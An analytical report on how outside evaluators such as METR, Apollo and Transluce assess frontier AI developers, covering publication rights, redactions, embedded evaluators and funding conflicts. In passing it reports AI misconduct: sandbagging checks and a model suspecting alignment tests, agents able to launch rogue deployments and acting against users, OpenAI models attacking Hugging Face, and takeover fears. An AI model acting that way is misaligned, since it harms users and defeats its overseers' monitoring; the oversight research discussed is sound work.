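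OpenAI also asks evaluators to check for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Checking for cheating can change a result greatly. GPT-5.4's successes initially suggested a time horizon of about 13 hours, but METR cut the estimate to about 6 after people reviewed the runs and disqualified some.

Checks for sandbagging depend more on access. Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release or cause its developers to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, so its behaviour gave little sign of sandbagging. But in 52% of those samples, and in none of the comparison samples, its reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to its models' reasoning since GPT-5, but it could withhold that access in the next evaluation.

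### Who can change the draft

The playbook does not cover publication rights. OpenAI had already written in November 2025 that it reviews and approves publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the same day, with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text. The report on GPT-5.6 Sol carried the same notice seven months later.

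METR explained in a footnote that, for GPT-5.6 Sol, it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and intellectual property but would not approve conclusions about safety or risk. METR reported that the review did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone. It was also free to publish any part of the evaluation that relied only on information that had since become public. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

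METR understood OpenAI's review as a check for secrets, whereas OpenAI's published account says it also covers factual accuracy. A developer is well placed to catch evaluators' mistakes, but a developer that dislikes a conclusion will often sincerely believe that it is inaccurate. The published contract language doesn't limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing approval, so METR was relying on goodwill as well as on the contract.

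METR's Lucas Sato said that OpenAI's review of the earlier report on GPT-5 removed some details and wording about the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on August 1, six days before publication. He said that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. However, readers lost some of the material they would have needed to judge those conclusions themselves.

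For Opus 5.5, METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version, which appeared in Anthropic's system card. METR could presumably have refused to approve wording it considered misleading. But readers of the final text can't tell which sentences, if any, Anthropic edited.

In its GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight that the public could rely on. It also called the exercise an excellent step forward because it let METR and OpenAI try out methods of outside evaluation without first building a formal oversight relationship. Both statements seem right, since METR learned things about the model that it could not have learned alone, but OpenAI kept a veto over some of what METR could tell others.

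### One report on four companies

METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May 2026 under different terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how quickly it was improving.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation | Frontier Risk Report |
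|---|---|---|
| Subject | One model | AI agents inside four companies |
| Timing | Before the model's release | February 16 to March 16, whatever the companies were releasing |
| Developer's control of the text | Approval of the whole post | Approval of its own non-public information, and a week's notice of the draft |
| How a developer could withhold findings | Refuse approval of conclusions that rely on non-public information | Redact its information, or leave before approving any of it |

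METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report covering all four. The companies received a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments, to improve accuracy or add information. Their agreements gave them no right to approve the public report.

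METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without anyone's knowledge or permission. It examined the agents' means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that they plausibly had all three for small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security measures and monitoring. It expected that robustness to increase substantially in the following months. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR also documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

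Assessing a company at regular intervals can cover models that a predeployment evaluation would reach too late or miss, because a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Regular assessments also don't have to be finished by a launch date. But each one describes a single period, and the companies may be using stronger models by the time the report appears.

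### What METR says was wrong with the pilot

METR lists the pilot's weaknesses in the same document. The most serious is that any company could leave, for any reason and without public notice, until it approved the use of its non-public information. Because the private report came before that approval, a company could read METR's conclusions about it and then withdraw.

Issuers in Bolton and colleagues' model of credit ratings have the same advantage. No company could veto the report on the other companies, but each could remove itself from it. If a company with especially worrying results had left, METR's findings about the others could have been accurate and still have made the industry look safer than it was. Readers would not know about such an exit if it was silent.

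METR offered the option because its work depends on good relationships with developers. Offering it may have been necessary to get four competitors to join an untested process, and a report on four companies is more informative than no report. This reason will be less persuasive once developers know what such an assessment involves. METR could then announce the participants at the start, so that readers would know if one was later missing from the report.

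A second weakness is that the report doesn't disclose every redaction. Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted this only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR calls this a subjective judgement and says that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. Without a note, readers can't tell whether the company removed nothing or removed something that METR thought unimportant. Marking every deletion would solve this without revealing what was removed, although METR would have to persuade the companies to accept it.

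METR also set a relatively high bar for challenging a redaction, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Careful authors do leave out claims they can't defend, but METR may have demanded stronger evidence for unflattering claims than for flattering ones, because a company would hardly object to being flattered.

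METR stands by its conclusions despite these choices, and recommends clearer standards for what future assessors and the public should see. The developer's loss of the approval right did not guarantee that the public would see more evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that when METR assessed Anthropic alone from August to October, the company used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In that case, METR told its readers about the removal.

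### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse what had happened after its models attacked Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. METR's *Updates* page lists a proposal for such investigations dated July 28, the day before the researchers' first visit to OpenAI. METR wanted independent researchers to lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. It also wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

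OpenAI's terms were much narrower. OpenAI limited the investigation to July 7–13 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Besides the seven agreed questions and the ban on querying the main model, the terms let OpenAI redact non-public information from the report (Goyal and colleagues). The investigators could read the models' logs only in OpenAI's offices.

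The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* notes that the events under investigation lasted about two months. OpenAI's own report covered the whole period, but in less depth. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said that the outside investigation covered only a small part of the incident, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the damage to OpenAI's own infrastructure probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether the company was fixing the problem. The public had to rely largely on OpenAI for information about events outside the one week that the investigation covered.

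OpenAI first invited the three researchers for two days, then asked them back twice to address unanswered questions, for a total of six days. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that their view of the incident changed in big ways over the six days. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the researchers would probably have published a substantially different account, or none.

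Even six days left the team little time to read more than 1,000 very long transcripts, so they stayed until ten at night and used AI to go through them. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, said the AI tools were a little sloppy. Hjalmar Wijk, his counterpart at METR, found the tools "very credulous" about the reasoning in the transcripts. With more time on site, the team could have checked more of the AI's work themselves.

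METR and Redwood said they had edited the August report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. In June, when OpenAI had the right to approve the text on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR reported no change of tone. OpenAI seems to have had narrower formal power over the August report, yet its comments had more effect on how that report read, so a contract evidently determines only part of a developer's influence over a draft.

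The investigators stood by their findings, praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them and called it an excellent precedent. The result partly supports them. Their 91-page report was the most comprehensive account of the incident at the time and included alarming details that OpenAI had not published. OpenAI did not have to invite anyone, and it said it would use what it had learned to support later investigations better.

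They also acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. By October, they and the developers were negotiating, among other things, a contract that would give evaluators full control of the text. The same worry would remain under such a contract, because a developer unhappy with one report could still decline to commission the next.

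## Placing evaluators inside the company

METR and Redwood Research had only six days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. An embedded evaluator works on the developer's premises and inside its systems for weeks or months. They can follow a model through training and internal use, and may find problems that the agreed questions don't cover. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees this kind of access, and OpenAI agreed to narrower pilots with four organisations.

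### The comparison with bank examiners

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluation on September 12. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

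A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, so a joint slowdown requires each company to know that the others are keeping their word. Amodei therefore made embedded evaluators the first of his three steps, followed by coordination among democracies and then worldwide coordination. The evaluators would verify that a company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. In a later passage quoted in The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he described these evaluators as permanent.

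Amodei cited banking as a precedent. In the United States, government examiners have long worked full-time at the largest banks, where they read internal records and question managers. But the examiners work for public agencies, and the banks don't choose them. The law requires banks to give examiners access to their records, and the agencies can fine a bank or order it to change its practices. Anthropic chose METR and has no comparable legal duty to admit it or act on its findings.

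In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR was not, because it had too few staff, was too close socially to the people it would assess, and had only authority that Anthropic could revoke. Gyges published the piece four days after Amodei's essay and a month before Anthropic announced METR's terms. Those terms answered some questions about access and publication, but they gave METR no power to stop a training run or a release.

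Security specialists quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* disagreed about how much six people could achieve. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs pointed out that large banks get whole teams of rotating resident examiners. He expected METR's team to spend most of its capacity just keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

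METR can publish its findings, unlike bank examiners, whose detailed findings about a bank are normally confidential. But the examiners' agency can act on the findings itself, while METR has to rely on Anthropic, Anthropic's customers or the government to act after reading its reports. Redactions are therefore a more serious problem for an AI evaluator than for a bank examiner.

### What the companies promised in September

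OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the same day that evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would use them too, Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

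On September 29 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The one-page agreement is voluntary, and although Trump called it "morally binding", nobody can enforce it in court. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

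IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. It also promised to have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them, and to have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

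The Accord doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. It also doesn't explain how the outside reviews should work. In practice, each company can decide which reviewers to bring in, how much to show them, how often to have them back and how much of the result to publish. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that turning the four layers into law over time might make sense.

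The outside review in the Accord is also narrower than the one in Amodei's essay. The Accord's auditor assesses whether a company's controls are functioning as intended, so a weak monitor could pass if it works as designed. Amodei also wanted evaluators to help judge the models themselves and how companies train them.

### The negotiations over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed, according to one of those evaluators.

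The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises could take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company employees to observe the evaluators at work. Another would have barred evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both would make leaks less likely, but an observer might overhear what an employee tells the evaluators in confidence. A ban on working at two companies would make it harder to compare the companies, and evaluators are already scarce. NPR cites an estimate that only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work.

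Anthropic replied that "significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what to publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose that it had made major redactions.

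These replies are consistent with much of what Reuters reported. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted the right to approve some evaluators. OpenAI described its position at the time Reuters asked, which may have differed from its position on October 5. If OpenAI keeps to that description, its terms will be better than in June, when METR needed OpenAI's approval for the entire GPT-5.6 Sol post.

However, the difference between approval and redaction depends on who decides what is confidential. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. If a developer can label any such information confidential, it can remove the reasons for a conclusion without changing the conclusion.

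### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms on October 15. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company acknowledges that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Outside evaluators would see this material and share their evidence and conclusions with the public. Anthropic also wants evaluators to be expert and independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they assess.

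Reuters describes three levels of access:

| Tier | Access | Anthropic's approval right | Anthropic's redaction right | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Yes, over publication | Covered by the approval right | SecureBio |
| Second | More information than the first tier | No | Yes, but the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions | – |
| Third | Employee-like | No | Similar to the second tier | METR |

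Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. It also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Reuters lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits to METR. A shorter Reuters report published by CNA gives similar categories as grounds for redaction, but mentions only certain details of architecture. Keeping customers' data private is easy to justify. Excluding architecture could matter more for safety, for example if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read.

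Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question the redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed. This gives Anthropic some reason to limit its redactions, because a public complaint from its chosen evaluator would be embarrassing. Readers still can't decide who is right, because they can't see the evidence.

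A developer with a right to redact can withhold a great deal. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's separate study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could accelerate other developers. The study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. But METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing the information it had agreed to protect, and a right to criticise redactions is least useful in such cases.

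Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup could show others how to go faster. This argument is serious because faster progress elsewhere would increase the risks that METR was studying. McCandlish added that the assessment had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it. The categories that Reuters and CNA list for embedded work don't obviously include research methods that might help a rival. METR's embedded reports should show how narrowly Anthropic interprets those categories.

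SecureBio has much less freedom in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, the company's written argument that the risks of its models and practices are acceptable. SecureBio had already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the current review. A trial period is a sensible way to find out whether an evaluator can handle secrets, but it also gives the evaluator a reason not to upset the company while the company decides whether to grant those rights and access.

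Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic announced, in mid-September. Its planned work includes evaluating models, testing them adversarially, and assessing whether they behave as intended. NPR reported that the Accenture evaluators would have access similar to that of employees. By mid-October, however, METR was the only evaluator in the top tier, and Anthropic described its other partnerships as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

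Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. A harsh report by Faculty could therefore make it harder for Accenture, its parent company, to promote the same products. NPR found no acknowledgement of this potential conflict in Accenture's or Anthropic's press release.

### Why evaluators need to talk to staff

An embedded evaluator can search a company's records but may not know which are incomplete or which internal tests the staff distrust, and employees can point these out. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in an NPR story that interviews with staff help outside researchers find their blind spots (republished by HeadTopics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

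Suppose five employees know about a serious flaw and each has a 50% chance of mentioning it to the evaluator. If they decide independently, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. If they become afraid for their jobs and each employee's chance drops to 5%, the chance that the evaluator hears about the flaw falls to 23%, even though the evaluator's formal access hasn't changed.

This concern arose around the beginning of October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express (2026) and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reported both sides of the dispute.

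Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied leaking any. OpenAI told Wang it was firing her because she had access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

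OpenAI's research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. They said the breach of trust was significant and went beyond what the researchers had discussed in their public letter, and they denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. The company told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that their mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

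OpenAI did not say publicly what information it meant, who had received it or which rules it had applied. It is therefore unclear whether the three leaked anything, or whether their safety warnings influenced the decision. The researchers believe the official reasons were a pretext, but this is an inference. OpenAI gave no public evidence for its claim of a wider breach. METR declined to comment.

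Both sides could also be partly right. OpenAI may have found real violations, and its rules or its explanations may still have left other employees unsure what they could safely tell an evaluator. The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and to work in ways that had been integral to the job. OpenAI replied that many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations. If employees are unsure which conversations could get them fired, some will avoid evaluators even if every dismissal was justified.

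### OpenAI's four pilots

In mid-November OpenAI announced embedded assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme and the choice of partners. He noted, however, that OpenAI had not mentioned Altman's stronger promise of employee-like access, and concluded that the pilots did not fulfil that promise.

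Apollo has the longest announced pilot, in which a team of six will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to control them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides this question into whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. Apollo plans two public reports.

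OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information when sharing it is technically infeasible or a security risk, or to protect intellectual property, and that it chooses which employees Apollo may speak to.

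If any other employee contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. This is unlikely to reassure an employee who wants to report a problem privately, particularly after the dismissals. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule could prevent Apollo from publishing office rumours as facts, but it lets OpenAI block a finding that only its employees can support. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

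Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks from early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, says that the lab's access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read the models' raw chains of thought, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and selected internal evaluations. They may request more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

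OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions. More importantly, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders can't test. The public will therefore miss some of the most useful information this pilot could provide.

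The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's findings without redactions, and Transluce can take disputes directly to it. Because the committee can delay a release, it might be able to do more about a worrying result than most members of the public. But outsiders would not necessarily know whether the committee had received such a result or acted on it.

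METR plans to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR can test versions of the model from that run and read records of the model's behaviour and the monitors' warnings. It will choose its own priorities within these limits. OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is smaller than METR proposed in October, when METR asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would normally have. The two organisations also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

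Goodfire is an interpretability company, so it studies what happens inside models. It will use its own platform to help find and fix problems during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it also plans to publish some. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. The work is mostly what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, so it doesn't give the public a second judgement.

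Von Arx criticised the programme for its narrow scope and for not giving any assessor access to the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The pilots have one advantage over many predeployment evaluations because OpenAI and the evaluators announced them in advance, so readers will know a report is missing if Apollo or Transluce never publishes one.

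### How the arrangements compare with the evaluators' own conditions

Evaluators and researchers had set out what they wanted well before the October negotiations became public. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September 18, lists five conditions. More than 100 people had signed it at publication, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the number later passed 200. Some signatories lead or work for organisations that could do the evaluating, so they have an interest in good terms, but the conditions are also reasonable for a reader who wants to trust the result.

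| Minimum condition | METR at Anthropic | Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control, no other significant business with the developer and no payment that depends on findings | METR decides its conclusions, subject to redactions | Transluce has editorial control, subject to redactions and the ban on internal-only results, and takes no payment |
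| Several organisations with different expertise, free to report disagreements | METR is alone in the top tier | OpenAI has four assessors with different tasks |
| Openness about methods, access and terms; direct contact with the board; only time-limited redactions to protect critical interests | METR can describe its limits and dispute redactions | Both can explain their limits; Transluce can contact a board committee but can't publish results on internal-only models |
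| Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding | Not among the terms Reuters reports | Not among the terms Transluce lists |
| Access like that of highly privileged employees, except for customers' and other outsiders' data, with private conversations with staff | Close, but without model architecture or legally privileged information | Limited access; Apollo's contacts with staff need approval |

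METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest overall but falls short on access, because the Forum would allow exceptions only for customers' and other third parties' data. SecureBio's work for Anthropic doesn't meet the condition on editorial control, because Anthropic must approve what SecureBio publishes. Faculty has a problem with independence because Accenture does other business with Anthropic.

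OpenAI involves more organisations than Anthropic, though the value of that depends on whether their work overlaps. The Forum wants evaluators to report how their conclusions differ from one another's. Four assessors who each study a different question can cover more topics, but they have fewer chances to catch each other's mistakes.

Protection from retaliation is the condition with the least visible progress. A company can still punish an evaluator it doesn't pay by refusing to renew the evaluator's access. The Forum's letter asks companies to protect evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions, but not the employees who help them. The OpenAI dispute exposed this gap two weeks later.

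### Google and the rest of the industry

The White House Accord commits Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to using an outside auditor or evaluator, but not to giving one a desk or employee-like access. Google and Meta had already let METR study their internal models for its Frontier Risk Report in the spring, and Google had tested a Gemini model in secure enclaves, but neither arrangement embedded evaluators in the company. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter welcomed Nadella's post about outside evaluators, among other posts, but Microsoft didn't join the Accord.

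In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Its five elements were embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI-driven self-improvement, and a slower pace of development. A legal requirement would make AI evaluators more like bank examiners, because a developer could no longer avoid scrutiny by declining to invite anyone. But if the developer could still choose its evaluator, it would keep an advantage that no bank has over its examiners.

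## Who pays and chooses the evaluator, and how its verdict becomes credible

The choice of evaluator is only one source of a developer's influence. An evaluator may also need the developer's money, or its permission to test unreleased models. Its staff may have worked for the developer or may hope to. The two may also share an outlook that leads both to worry about some dangers and overlook others. Refusing the developer's money does not remove the other dependencies.

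### Donors, customers and free computing

METR accepts no funding from AI companies, and its *Why donate?* page rules out donations made by those companies' employees or at their direction. Foundations and individual donors pay for most of its work. The UK AI Security Institute also contributes, and a small part of METR's income comes from advising the European AI Office.

METR's funding has grown quickly. It announced about $17 million in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), it sought about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in 2026. By August 2026, it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. METR can now publish an unwelcome report without worrying about salaries. Donors can have preferences too, and METR's funding page lists many of them but not how much each gave.

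METR still uses free computing credits from the companies it assesses. A theft in March 2026 gave outsiders a rare idea of what such credits are worth. METR (2026) reports that an attacker stole a key to its account for public models and, over three weeks, used about $600,000 of credits that a developer had supplied free. METR was slow to notice, partly because it wasn't paying and so had no natural limit on spending. With $71 million, METR could probably buy a good deal of computing itself, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model.

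Commercial evaluators get their money from customers or investors. This can give Vals AI, a startup that tests models on legal and financial work, a reason to be accurate, because a law firm choosing a model wants to know which one makes fewer mistakes. The incentive weakens if developers become the main customers. Accenture is large enough to survive without any one evaluation contract, but it also promotes Anthropic's products.

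Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a strict separation between auditing a company and doing other business with it. Accenture would probably have to choose between the two. They also want audit firms not to rely on any one client for a material share of their revenue. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, which would be difficult in frontier AI. An evaluator that earned equal fees from five developers, and had no other income, would get 20% from each.

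An evaluator's ownership can also change after it wins official approval. Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* announced the company's agreement with the US government's AI Safety Institute in February 2025. Four months later Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion and hired its chief executive.

### What OpenAI paid for in FrontierMath

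Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with under 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI updated its paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support. Until then, neither the public nor many of the mathematicians who had written the problems knew that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

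OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, explained that the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Besiroglu called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train on the material.

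Epoch AI then wrote in a fuller account that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch AI would withhold the solutions to 50 of them. A much higher score on the other 250 would suggest that a model had learned from their solutions. But 50 problems are too few to reveal a small advantage. For a model that solves about 25%, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 13 percentage points between the two sets.

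When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. The low score doesn't prove that OpenAI had trained on them. OpenAI's December chart already included a lower figure close to 10%, and Epoch AI noted that the higher one might reflect more computing power, a better scaffold or a different selection of problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI tested in December.

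Epoch AI later published an unflattering score, which suggests that OpenAI's money had not stopped it from doing so. The contract did more harm by keeping the funding secret, because mathematicians could not consider it when deciding whether to contribute, and readers first saw the benchmark without knowing that one of the companies it ranked had paid for it.

### Shared staff and effective altruism

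AI safety specialists often move between companies, evaluators and governments. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before founding AVERI, one of the evaluators that tested a Gemini model in a secure enclave. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

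Critics have also criticized people at METR and other evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good and many of whose members prioritize preventing an AI catastrophe. Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. Having friends inside a company might make an evaluator lenient, while a strong fear of catastrophe might make it alarmist.

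A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the OpenAI board after the investigation ended, but the relationship could still matter in future work on OpenAI. METR says its reports disclose any conflict it can't remove. Companies and safety officials also replied that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. That is a good reason to use their expertise, but it makes disclosure more important.

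In 2025, METR published an experiment in which experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them faster. METR would have had little reason to publish this result if it simply wanted to make AI look powerful.

A shared outlook probably has more influence on which questions evaluators ask. METR openly prioritises the risk of humanity losing control of AI. Brundage and colleagues found that assessments using non-public information concentrated on biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear and deception risks. Emotional dependence on chatbots gets less attention, although it already affects ordinary users. Eric Syphard, who leads AI at the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations also don't measure how often models create software vulnerabilities.

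Evaluators with separate staff can still share funding and test material. Open Philanthropy, a funder long associated with effective altruism, reports that the UK and US government institutes tested models before deployment using several benchmarks it had funded. If two institutes use the same flawed test, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether auditors become more honest when companies no longer choose and pay them. Gujarat already required many industrial plants to have yearly environmental audits. Each plant hired an auditor who measured its pollution, and the report went to the state regulator. Auditors who reported high pollution risked losing the client.

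Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described the experiment in their 2013 paper *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, used a new system in 2009 and 2010, while the rest kept the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate. The engineers also took measurements at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare how honestly the two groups of auditors reported.

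Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so better recruitment alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

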